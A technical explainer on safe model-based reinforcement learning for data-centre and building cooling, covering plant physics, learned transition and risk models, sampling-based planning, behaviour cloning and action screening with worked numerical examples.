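# Safe model-based reinforcement learning for physical control systems, with learned risk models that screen actions

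## The control problem and the parts of the controller

Safe model-based reinforcement learning controls physical equipment with software that learns from data how the equipment responds. One learned model, the transition model, predicts the equipment's next state from its present state and an action. A planner uses those predictions to look for an efficient course of action. A second learned model, the risk model, estimates how likely an action is to break a safety limit, or how badly it would do so, and a screening rule rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high. Engineers have tried the approach most on the cooling systems of data centres and large buildings, where there is a lot of energy to save. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use.

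### How a cooling plant works

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, which the cooling plant has to carry outdoors. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) describes a typical plant, which does this in three loops. In the air loop, air units (large cabinets with a fan and a coil full of cold water) blow cold air into the server hall and draw the warmed air back. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water through those coils and return it to a chiller, which works like a very large household fridge. The chiller passes the heat to the condenser-water loop, where an outdoor cooling tower removes it by evaporating some of the water. When the weather is cold enough, the tower can cool the water without the chiller's compressor, which engineers call free cooling.

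Servers usually stand in rows, with the fronts of two rows sharing a cold aisle and the backs sharing a hot one. Some of the densest servers now use liquid cooling at the chip, but the heat still has to leave the building. Large buildings occupied by people use much the same cooling equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work on two such sites, a university campus and a block containing shops, flats and a clinic. At both, the demand for cooling varies with the number of people inside.

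Most of this equipment runs on simple control loops. Each loop tries to hold one quantity at a setpoint, a target value such as a supply-air temperature of 18 °C. The usual device is a PID controller, which moves a fan or valve according to the gap between the reading and the setpoint: the size of the gap now (proportional), the gap added up over time (integral) and the speed at which it is changing (derivative). Many plants leave out the derivative term. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives that shorter version as what most production liquid-cooling systems run today:

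coolant flow = m₀ + Kₚ·e + Kᵢ·∫e dt

Here e is the rack's temperature minus its setpoint, m₀ is a base flow, Kₚ and Kᵢ are hand-tuned weights, and the valve's range limits the result. The rule reacts only after the temperature has changed. Reading the sensor, computing the flow and turning the valve take 30 to 50 seconds on real hardware, while a computing job can reach full heat output in two seconds.

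PID loops also don't coordinate with each other. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server floor with many dozens of air units, each with its own controller. Some units could end up doing little while their neighbours ran at full capacity, so Google had added a supervisory layer of rules to even out the work. Chiller plants also have a rule-based layer, the Sequence of Operations, which chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. Its rules are coarse. For example, colder condenser water requires more power at the tower but saves power at the chiller, and the best balance depends on load and weather. Yet at one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, the rules kept the condenser water temperature setpoint fixed.

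A learned controller can work at either level. BCOOLER, the system of Luo and colleagues, recommends setpoints, which the existing controllers then track. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this arrangement supervisory. The controllers of Lazic and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues set fan speeds and valve openings directly.

### Why saving energy brings the hall closer to its limit

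Fans show the conflict most clearly. A fan's power draw is proportional to the cube of its speed, so at half speed it uses an eighth of the power. *Replace Standard Fans with Variable Speed Fans*, a page from the US government's ENERGY STAR efficiency programme, attributes 5 to 10% of a data centre's total energy use to the fans in air units.

Take a hall whose servers give off 100 kW of heat while 10 kg of air passes through every second. It takes about 1.005 kJ to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, so once temperatures have settled:

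hall temperature = supply temperature + heat ÷ (1.005 × airflow)

The air warms by 100 ÷ 10.05, or about 10 °C, so supply air at 18 °C reaches about 28 °C. If the operator slows the fans so that airflow falls by 30%, to 7 kg a second, fan power drops to 0.7³, or about 34%, of what it was. But the same heat now goes into less air, which warms by 14.2 °C and brings the hall to about 32.2 °C. If the limit is 32 °C, the change saves two thirds of the fan power but causes a constraint violation, a moment at which a measured quantity passes its safety limit.

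The 32 °C limit comes from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) reproduces its ranges for the air entering a server: 18 to 27 °C is recommended, and 15 to 32 °C is allowable for A1, the strictest class of equipment. Wang and colleagues apply the limit to the air of the whole hall, and the example above follows them. This is a stricter test, because servers in well-sealed aisles might still be taking in air at 18 °C when the hall reaches 32 °C, unless the air units supply less air than the servers' fans draw and hot exhaust leaks back to the intakes.

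The limit is also partly the operator's choice, and a controller has to accept whatever value the operator sets. The allowable range covers the conditions in which manufacturers have checked that equipment functions, which is a weaker test than checking that it lasts. ASHRAE has cited two very large operators that reported exceeding the recommended 27 °C, Facebook at 29.4 °C and Microsoft at 35 °C in Dublin.

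Saving energy elsewhere mostly calls for the same changes as saving fan power. Warmer supply air allows warmer chilled water, which makes the chillers more efficient and allows more hours of free cooling. But servers speed up their own fans in warm air, which offsets some of the savings. Van Geet and Sickinger give an example in which raising the intake air from 25 to 33 °C could increase server fan speed by 30% and more than double the fans' power use. They write that the cooling savings are still much larger in most cases.

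Running a plant close to its limit tends to be cheapest, and the stated goal of Lazic and colleagues was to operate near the upper bounds without exceeding them. Operators have good reason to stay further from the limit, because nearly 20% of high-impact outages cost more than a million dollars, according to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

### The task in mathematical form

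Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choice of actions from the rewards that follow them. It begins by writing the task as a Markov decision process. This has a state (what the sensors report), an action (what the controller can set), a rule for how the state changes, and a reward for each time step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, plus chance. Real plants satisfy this only roughly, since no set of sensors captures everything. A policy is a rule that turns states into actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

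maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A constrained process adds limits that the policy has to respect while it earns that reward. Three research groups filled in the same form quite differently:

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | chillers, towers and pumps of large buildings | air units in a server hall | simulated server hall |
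| State | 50 readings | about 80 readings | 5 readings |
| Action | 12 setpoints and on/off choices | 22 fan speeds and valve openings, for 11 units | supply-air temperature and airflow |
| Time step | 5 minutes | data every 2 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reward | minus the energy used | penalties for fan power, valve opening and warm air | steady temperature, less total power |
| Safety | 59 limits on actions, 24 on readings | penalties within the reward | hall below 32 °C with high probability |

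Whether an action counts as safe can depend on the horizon, the stretch of future over which the controller checks a limit. Suppose the hall in the example holds 1,000 cubic metres of air, about 1,200 kg. Under the heat-balance equation that Wang and colleagues use, the hall is at about 31.5 °C five minutes after the 30% cut, still within the 32 °C limit. It passes the limit after about eight and a half minutes, so a controller that checked only one five-minute step ahead would have allowed the cut. A real hall would warm more slowly, because racks and walls also absorb heat.

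BCOOLER looked 15 minutes ahead. This was too short a horizon for deciding how many chillers to run, because each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for that decision.

### Limits on actions and limits on future readings

Some limits apply to the action itself, such as "Set this chiller no higher than 42 °F" (about 6 °C). Software can enforce these limits exactly because it can check each action before sending it. For example, Lazic and colleagues confined every fan and valve to a safe range and capped how far each could move in one step.

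Other limits apply to what the sensors will read later. Whether a water temperature stays below 45 °F over the next few steps, for example, depends on the action, but also on the weather, the load and the state of the equipment, so a controller can only predict whether the limit will hold. In the example hall, cutting airflow by 20% takes the air to about 30.4 °C and roughly halves the fan power. If the servers' heat then rises by 15%, the same fan setting gives 32.3 °C. A limit on fan speed would have prevented this only if someone had set it for the worst load.

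Luo and colleagues concluded that they could not guarantee limits on readings. Their site managers would accept a small amount of violation, though the team found it very hard to get them to put a price on it. They settled for a controller that respects the limits if its predictions are correct. Wang and colleagues wrote the same concession into the mathematics as a chance constraint, a requirement to respect a limit with at least a stated probability:

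P(hall temperature ≤ 32 °C) > 1 − ε, for some small ε

Exact limits also cause problems. Facility managers had never had to write down their rules so precisely, and the 59 action limits sometimes contradicted one another, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action.

### Learning without trial and error

Reinforcement learning has two main forms. A model-free method learns from experience which actions lead to high reward, without learning how the plant works. A model-based method learns a transition model and uses it to train a policy or to plan. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes model-free learning as needing a lot of data and having no built-in guarantee. Model-based learning typically needs fewer samples from the real system, and its safety comes from what the designer adds, such as filters on the actions.

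In textbook reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and observes the results. On a working cooling plant, this can overheat the servers. Wang and colleagues measured the risk in a simulator, using a model-free learner that lost reward whenever the hall strayed from its desired temperature range. Over 50 simulated days, or 4,800 control periods, the hall exceeded the 32 °C limit more than 1,000 times in the worst settings. Some violations exceeded the limit by more than 15 °C, even with the target at a cautious 21 °C. The learner learns nothing from the penalty until the hall has already overheated. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) likewise identifies early exploration as the most dangerous stage, and *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) raises the same objection to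 standard reinforcement learning.

It would also take far too long. One earlier controller for building ventilation, which Wang and colleagues cite, needed 500,000 interactions, which would take nearly five years at one every five minutes. Luo and colleagues got about 300 samples a day from their plant, and the facility manager expected the system to perform as well as the existing rules within a few weeks.

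One option is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past operation without touching the plant during training. But conventional controllers do much the same thing every day, so their logs cover a narrow range of actions, and Zhan and colleagues warn that a learner can badly overestimate the value of actions outside that range. Some engineers allow a little exploration on live equipment within tight bounds. Lazic and colleagues varied fan and valve settings at random within safe ranges for a few hours. About 5% of the time, BCOOLER tries an action whose outcome is less certain, choosing only among actions that have passed its safety check.

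### One five-minute step

The complete design has six parts, and few systems have had all six. *SafeCool* (Wan, Duan and colleagues, 2023) combined a transition model, a separate risk model and a planner in simulation. Wang and colleagues used a policy that copied the existing controller, along with a physics-based correction of risky actions. BCOOLER has a safety check and a fallback, but no transition model that steps forward in time. It directly predicts energy use and the worst readings of the next 15 minutes.

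In the example hall, the sensors report 28 °C, 100 kW of heat and 10 kg of air a second. A policy trained by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to copy the existing controller's recorded actions, proposes leaving the airflow unchanged. This gives the planner a sensible starting point. The planner tries variations, including 8 and 7 kg a second, and the transition model predicts where each would lead over the next three steps. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with fresh readings.

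A flow of 7 kg a second is the best option on energy alone. The risk model now estimates each option's chance of exceeding 32 °C within 15 minutes. This estimate is needed because a transition model that is right on average can still be wrong by half a degree on a given afternoon, enough to push a plan that ends at 31.8 °C over the limit. The action screen is the rule that uses the risk estimate to accept, reject, change or replace an action. It usually requires a safety margin, a distance from the limit that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. Here it rejects 7 kg a second and accepts 8, at which the temperature should settle at 30.4 °C.

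The controller then sends the new airflow setting to the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system for Google's data centres in which prediction and selection run in the cloud, and the local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before acting on it. The cycle starts again five minutes later.

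If no action passes the screen, a fallback controller takes over, normally the rule-based program that ran the plant before. BCOOLER handed control back to the rule-based Sequence of Operations when it had no permitted action left or when a violation exceeded the tolerated amount. Staff at the building-controls company Trane then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

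## Predicting the plant, planning ahead and copying the existing controller

A cooling plant's logs record the sensor readings, the settings the old controller chose, and the readings a few minutes later. A designer can use these records to train a transition model, which predicts the later readings from the earlier ones and the chosen settings. The designer can also train a copy of the old controller, which predicts the settings from the earlier readings.

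### Fitting a transition model

Write xₜ for the state at step t, uₜ for the action and f for the transition model. The usual training loss is the mean squared error over N recorded steps:

loss = (1/N) Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ)‖²

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) describes a popular variant in which f predicts the change in the state instead of the new state. This suits cooling plants, where most readings barely change in five minutes.

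The simplest choice for f is linear regression, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where A and B are matrices of coefficients. A formula gives the best-fitting coefficients exactly:

[A B] = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of M holds one recorded state and action, and the matching column of X⁺ holds the state that followed. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, one can also compute a region that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But this region is meaningful only if the plant is linear, and a chiller plant is roughly linear only near its usual operating point.

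A Gaussian process can follow curves. It predicts from past records that resemble the present case, with a function called the kernel measuring the resemblance. For a new state and action z, it gives a mean and a variance:

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y holds the recorded outcomes, K the similarities among the records, k the similarity of z to each record, and σ² the noise. The term κ(z, z) is the variance before any data, and the data reduce it. Far from every record, k is close to zero, so the variance stays close to κ(z, z). A safety check needs uncertainty to grow away from the data, but whether it does depends on the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues fit bumpy terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty widened over the gap when the settings were well chosen, but bad settings gave wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Gaussian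 processes are also slow on large logs, because the fitting time grows with the cube of the number of records.

Neural networks cope better with large logs and many sensors. A plain network outputs only a prediction, so designers often train it to output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each reading. The loss is then the negative log-likelihood, which for a bell-shaped error is, up to a constant:

loss = ½ log σ² + (xₜ₊₁ − μ)² / 2σ²

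The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises an error more when σ is small, so the best σ is the typical size of the error. This σ captures the plant's ordinary scatter, but not the uncertainty that comes from having no data. To estimate that uncertainty, designers train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the logs are dense and to differ elsewhere, so some controllers use the disagreement as a risk signal. But the predictions may also be similar where data is sparse, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

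A physics-based model starts from an equation, such as the heat balance of the hall, and needs data only to estimate a few coefficients. *Electricity Price-Aware Scheduling of Data Center Cooling* (2025) uses an equation with terms for the computers' heat, exchange with the outdoors, the cooling action and the building's thermal inertia. Such a model can express uncertainty only about its coefficients. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, distinguish this from uncertainty about the equation itself. If the equation has no term for hot exhaust leaking back to the servers' intakes, no range of coefficients will account for the leak. A common compromise is to keep the equation and train a flexible model on the remaining error.

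Including physics in the model does seem to help when data are limited. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) trained two models on five days of data-centre records and tested them on the other two days of that week. The physics-informed model's average errors were within 5%, compared with 7 to 9% for the purely data-driven one. Even so, a 5% error on a return-air temperature of 30 °C is 1.5 °C, and a test on two days from the same week is weak evidence of accuracy in another season. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that cooling behaviour changes with the workload, the equipment and the weather, so the model needs updating during operation. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that studies rarely connect accuracy to the energy actually saved, so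 it's also unclear how much a more accurate model helps.

A model can also do well on such tests and be badly wrong about what an action does. Let x be the hall's temperature above its setpoint and u the extra airflow, in suitable units. Suppose the true rule is that the next x equals 0.9x − 0.3u. If the old controller always sets u = x, then in the logs x always falls to 0.6x. The rule "next x = 0.6x" fits perfectly, although it gives airflow no effect. The rule "next x = 0.4x + 0.2u" also fits perfectly, although it has extra airflow warming the hall. In the regression formula, MMᵀ has no inverse, so the data don't determine the coefficients. Both rules would pass a test on unseen days from the same controller, and a planner that used either would turn the fans down.

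In real logs, sensor noise and manual changes usually keep the action from being fully determined by the plant's state, but the two often remain closely linked. The random changes that Lazic and colleagues made to fans and valves on Google's server floor separated them more reliably, because those changes were not responses to temperature.

### How errors build up over a plan

To look an hour ahead with a five-minute model, the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input, 12 times over. Engineers call this a rollout. Each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the error already there by some factor L. If the new errors all point the same way, the total after H steps is:

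error = ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, gives the same growth law for L above 1. With 0.1 °C of new error per step for 12 steps, the total is about 2.1 °C if errors grow by 10% a step and about 0.7 °C if they shrink by 10%. The gap widens quickly over longer plans:

| Factor L per step | Error after 12 steps (1 hour) | Error after 36 steps (3 hours) |
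|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 °C | 29.9 °C |
| 1.0 | 1.2 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 0.99 | 1.1 °C | 3.0 °C |
| 0.9 | 0.7 °C | 1.0 °C |

Independent random errors would partly cancel. In the 0.9 case, they would typically come to about 0.2 °C after an hour.

In most slow thermal systems, prediction errors shrink over time. If a hall is half a degree warmer than predicted, the air leaving it carries away more heat, and the hall drifts back towards the prediction. In the example hall, with 7 kg of air a second and no heat stored in racks or walls, such an error would shrink by 83% in five minutes. Stored heat slows this down. With a factor of 0.9, an error takes about 33 minutes to halve.

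Lambert and colleagues support this with experiments on small artificial systems whose stability they could set. They trained neural networks on each system and measured the error of long rollouts. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, grew much faster as the systems approached instability, and was too large to plot in unstable ones. Stability affected the error more than the type of model or the training method did. The literature's warnings about runaway errors come largely from robotics, where tasks such as balancing a pole or flying a quadrotor are unstable, so they apply only partly to cooling.

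However, even when a plant is stable, the fitted model can carry errors forward for much longer than the plant does, especially if an important quantity, such as wall temperature, has no sensor. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden quantities and one noisy measurement. The true system has a factor of 0.9, but the one-step model fitted to the measurement has a factor of 0.99. With 0.1 °C of new error per step, the total error would level off at 1 °C with the true factor and 10 °C with the fitted one.

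One remedy is to train a separate predictor for each distance ahead, so that no prediction feeds into another. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, a one-step model makes the best use of the data if the sensors capture the full state. If they don't, these direct predictors are at least as accurate once there is enough data, and sometimes much more accurate. A one-step model trained on the errors of whole rollouts falls between the two in both cases. BCOOLER uses direct prediction for the worst readings in the next 15 minutes.

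The natural correction also weakens when the chiller is already at full capacity, because warmer return air then produces warmer supply air and L moves towards 1. In halls full of AI hardware, the new error in each step can be the bigger problem, because a computing job can raise the heat load within seconds. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* warns that a minor prediction error can immediately break a service agreement if it occurs while the operator is reducing cooling to relieve the power grid.

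### Planning by sampling

Even with a perfect model, the planner couldn't try every option. Five airflow settings over 12 steps already give 244 million sequences. Sampling-based MPC tries a few hundred or a few thousand instead:

1. Read the sensors and propose N action sequences, each H steps long.
2. Roll each sequence out through the transition model.
3. Score each one by adding up its predicted rewards, often with an estimate of the reward that lies beyond the horizon.
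4. Refine the proposals, using the scores.
5. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan.
6. At the next time step, read the sensors and start again.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses a bare version with no refinement, which simply picks the sequence with the highest score. The cross-entropy method refines by keeping the best few sequences, working out their average and spread, and drawing new sequences from that range, usually several times. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of all the sequences:

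plan = Σ exp(κRₙ)·aₙ / Σ exp(κRₙ)

Here aₙ is the nth sequence and Rₙ its score. A larger κ gives the best sequences more of the weight.

Suppose the planner compares three plans for the example hall, which hold airflow at 10, 8 or 7 kg a second for three steps, and scores them on fan power alone. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so the scores are −3.00, −1.54 and −1.03. With κ = 2, the weights are 1%, 26% and 72%, and the averaged plan is 7.3 kg a second. At that flow the hall would settle at about 31.6 °C.

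The planner never rolled out the 7.3 kg plan, so a safety check has to cover the average itself, not just the three plans behind it. Here that makes little difference, because 7.3 is between two tested values. But if half of the good plans run chiller 1 and the other half run chiller 2, their average switches each chiller half on. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reflect-then-Plan* that picking a sampled plan may work better than averaging when there are several distinct good plans.

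Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors. Each new sensor reading restarts the rollout from as much of the true state as the sensors capture, so a 0.7 °C error at step 12 matters only if it changes the first action. Computing time is rarely a problem for cooling, because the controller has minutes to compute each plan. A 2020 planner for simulated robots could plan 40 steps ahead about 40 times a second on one processor core and an ordinary graphics card.

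### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it will work, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would all produce the same temperature, using a model whose predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The model looks unbiased because its errors average zero, but the plan with the lowest predicted temperature will on average appear about 1.25 °C cooler than it really is. With 1,000 plans, the gap rises to about 1.6 °C. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable, unless the model also improves.

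Real errors are worse than this, because they are largest where the logs have no data. If the model wrongly predicts that some untried combination of fan speeds cools the hall at almost no cost, a thorough search will probably find that combination. Average accuracy on logged data doesn't reveal the problem, because the old controller never used those settings together.

*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) compared policies with and without planning on 30 sets of logged data from simulated robots. Without planning, a policy trained on the logs reached its goal 28.0% of the time. Adding a cross-entropy search over raw actions lowered success to 10.0%. Hu and Xu then ran the same kind of search over the noise input to a generative policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like those in the logs. Nearly everything the planner tried therefore resembled recorded behaviour, and success rose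 to 40.2%. A search method designed for the noise raised it to 52.1%.

Hu and Xu attribute the collapse to inflated scores for actions outside the data, which fits the numbers well. But staying near the data wasn't enough on its own. On the 12 locomotion datasets, cross-entropy search through the generative policy still did slightly worse than no planning (53.2% against 57.5%).

### Copying the existing controller

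The loss for behaviour cloning is much the same as for a transition model, with a policy π in place of f:

loss = (1/N) Σ ‖uₜ − π(xₜ)‖²

The copy has three uses. It can be the starting policy, so that the plant avoids the dangerous early stage of trial and error. It can propose actions to the planner, which keeps the planner near actions that the logs cover. It can also serve as a fallback controller, although the original is a better fallback wherever it can still run, because the copy adds its own errors. A copy makes more sense when the original was a human operator or a program too slow to run live. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks that copy an MPC planner because the copy is often much faster and takes the same time at every step.

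*Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning* (2023), a paper on teaching robots to reproduce demonstrated movements, describes how small copying errors can add up. Training checks the copy one step at a time from recorded states, but in use each output determines the next input. A slightly wrong action leads to a state that the old controller rarely visited. The copy has few training examples for that state, so its next action is likely to be worse.

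Suppose a copy of the existing controller has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day. If it recovered at once, it would average about 0.3 bad steps a day. If it never recovered after its first mistake, it would average about 38. A cooling plant should be closer to 0.3, because the hall tends to return to familiar temperatures on its own.

Some of the copy's errors come from missing inputs. The integral term of a PID controller depends on earlier readings, so two moments with identical readings can require different valve positions. A copy given only the present readings can't distinguish them. Somalwar and colleagues note that predicting several actions at once partly remedies this, and another option is to add recent readings or actions to the inputs. Training with squared error causes a further problem when the logs contain different operating habits.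 If one operator prefers chiller 1 and another prefers chiller 2, the copy with the lowest loss outputs an action halfway between their choices.

The copy is also limited by the narrow range of actions in its data. At the site where the rules kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, a perfect copy would always propose that same setpoint. The planner has to vary the copy's actions to find savings. Slight changes offer little gain, and larger ones may save more, but the model's predictions become less reliable because it has less evidence for them.

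### Model-based offline planning, an early design

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) combined predicting the plant, planning ahead and copying the existing controller in a system called MBOP, which learned entirely from logs. MBOP is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still build on its structure.

MBOP trains a transition model that also predicts the reward, a cloned policy, and a value function that estimates the reward over a further period. Each is an ensemble of networks. At every step, MBOP builds a set of candidate plans from the current state. For each action in a plan, it takes an action from the cloned policy, adds random noise, and blends the result with the corresponding action from the previous plan. A single member of the transition ensemble predicts all the states in a given plan. MBOP averages the predicted rewards over all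 the members and adds the value estimate at the end of the plan. It then combines the plans with the MPPI formula and carries out the first action of the combined plan.

MBOP needed very little data. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart, it scored 803 after learning from about 50 seconds of logs, while the cloned policy alone scored 229. Removing the value function lowered the score to 715, and removing the cloned policy lowered it to 605. But removing both gave 727, and each figure had a spread of more than 100 points, so the test doesn't clearly show how much each part contributed. On a harder walking task, the versions missing one part generally did better than the version missing both.

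The gain from planning also varied. With logs of medium quality, MBOP scored 41.0 on a simulated two-legged walker against 15.4 for cloning, on a scale where 100 matches a fully trained policy. On a one-legged hopper, the two were nearly equal, at 48.8 and 48.1. MBOP did poorly with mixed logs, scoring 12.4 on the hopper, while an older method that used its model to train a policy scored 49.8. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold blamed MBOP's reliance on a cloned policy. They thought MBOP would suit plants where an operator works consistently but not optimally, which fairly describes many cooling plants.

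MBOP had no separate risk model. To impose a limit, the planner subtracted a penalty from the score of any plan predicted to cross it, so an operator could add a new limit without retraining. But when Argenson and Dulac-Arnold limited how high the walker could raise its torso, the walker kept to the limit only about 80% of the time.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

One change is that proposals can now come from generative policies, which can represent several different habits. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold had suggested replacing their cloned policy with one that could do this. Hu and Xu's policy, for example, can propose chiller 1 or chiller 2 without averaging them. *WorldPlanner* (2025) applied a similar idea to real robots, using a camera-based transition model trained on a few hours of unstructured play. Its action sampler, also a generative network, reduced the model's hallucinations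 (predictions of things that couldn't happen) during planning. The system handled three real tasks, and planning clearly beat cloning on a standard manipulation test.

In another line of work, the policy learns from the planner as well as from the old controller. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) guides the policy with the planner's whole range of proposed actions, because copying only the chosen ones can tie the policy too closely to what the planner already does. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) stores the planner's proposals and trains on them later. *GEM-MPC* (2026) draws proposals from two policies, one that copies the planner and one that explores around it. It also notes that stored plans can go out of date, unlike recorded temperature changes, because each plan reflects the model that existed when the planner made it. This work is less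 useful for a plant where experiments aren't possible, since the training loop of *Beyond Policy Alignment* begins by running the planner on the system itself.

Hu and Xu also question whether the model needs to predict the state at all. They trained theirs to predict only how close each action would bring the robot to its goal. On one task, this version succeeded 78.4% of the time, against 28.0% for a version trained to predict the next state, even though its state predictions were far worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to state prediction, because both versions first compressed their inputs, and on at least one task the state-predicting version failed because the compression discarded the information it needed. A cooling controller still needs state predictions, because it has to compare a predicted temperature with a limit in degrees.

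RefPlan, a method by Jeong and colleagues, is designed for plants that differ from their logs. A network uses the recent history to estimate which of many possible versions of the plant RefPlan is controlling. The planner then samples several of these versions, makes a plan for each and averages the plans. When Jeong and colleagues added RefPlan to policies from five offline learning methods, the policies' scores improved by 11.6% on average. LOOP, a 2021 successor to MBOP, improved them by 5.3%. RefPlan still scored higher when LOOP used 16 times as many samples, though in some tests the difference was close to zero.

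RefPlan's advantage was sometimes much larger when the simulated robot met conditions missing from its training data. On a steep slope, RefPlan earned 6,238 points, compared with 3,245 for LOOP and 2,123 for the original policy. On a hill, RefPlan's 1,224 points were still a poor result, though the original policy earned only 327.

RefPlan looks for plans that do well on average across the possible versions of the plant, which is a drawback for a cooling plant. It also penalises plans whose predicted reward varies between ensemble members, but that reward combines energy and temperature. RefPlan could still choose a plan that would overheat the hall in one version out of ten, if the plan saved enough energy in the other nine.

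## How a risk model is trained and used to screen actions

With a separate risk model, an action that fails the screen stays rejected however much energy it would save.

### Four kinds of risk model

Let M be the highest temperature that the hall reaches over the next h time steps, and let b be the limit. In the strict sense, a risk model estimates

risk(x, u) = P(M > b, given state x and action u)

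The designer also has to specify what happens after the first action. In the example hall, cutting the airflow to 7 kg a second breaks the limit if the controller keeps it there, but not if the controller restores full flow after five minutes.

Designers use four kinds of model, which differ mainly in the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict:

| Kind | Target | Loss | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
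| Violation classifier | 1 if M > b, otherwise 0 | cross-entropy | fixed, h steps |
| Peak predictor | M, in degrees | squared error | fixed, h steps |
| Safety value function | present violation, or discounted future risk | squared error | open-ended, fading with distance |
| Model uncertainty | no safety target | the transition model's own loss | one step or one rollout |

A violation classifier outputs a probability p. Each record has a label v, which is 1 if a violation followed within h steps and 0 if not, and the loss is

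loss = −[v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p)]

Designers often give the rare violations extra weight. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a focal loss, which concentrates training on the records that the model still gets wrong. But extra weight changes what the output means. If the true risk is q and each violation counts w times as much as an ordinary record, the loss is lowest at

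p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 99, a true risk of 1% produces an output of 50%. The designer has to convert the output back before comparing it with a limit on probability.

A peak predictor estimates M itself. BCOOLER uses this kind. Uneventful records help to train it too, and an operator can change the limit without retraining, whereas a classifier needs new labels for a new limit. However, squared error teaches the model the average peak, which the real peak will often exceed, so the screen also needs a spread. For an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance, the spread σ is given by

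σ² = average of the members' variances + variance of their means

The average variance represents the plant's ordinary scatter, and the variance of the means represents the members' disagreement. BCOOLER uses only the disagreement, which tends to shrink as data accumulate, while the scatter remains. If the members disagree by 0.3 °C and the scatter is 0.4 °C, the full spread is 0.5 °C.

A safety value function, or safety critic, looks further ahead. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs on the same equation:

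Q(x, u) = v + (1 − v) · γ · E[Q(x′, u′)]

Here v is 1 if the present state x breaks a limit, and x′ and u′ are the next state and action. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, so training adjusts each risk estimate using the estimate one step later. With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever breaking the limit. That suits a robot's short task, but almost any plant will break a limit over years of operation, so every action would score close to 1. A smaller γ avoids this, but Q is then no longer the probability of a violation within a stated time. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is sure to happen 12 steps ahead adds only 0.28 to Q.

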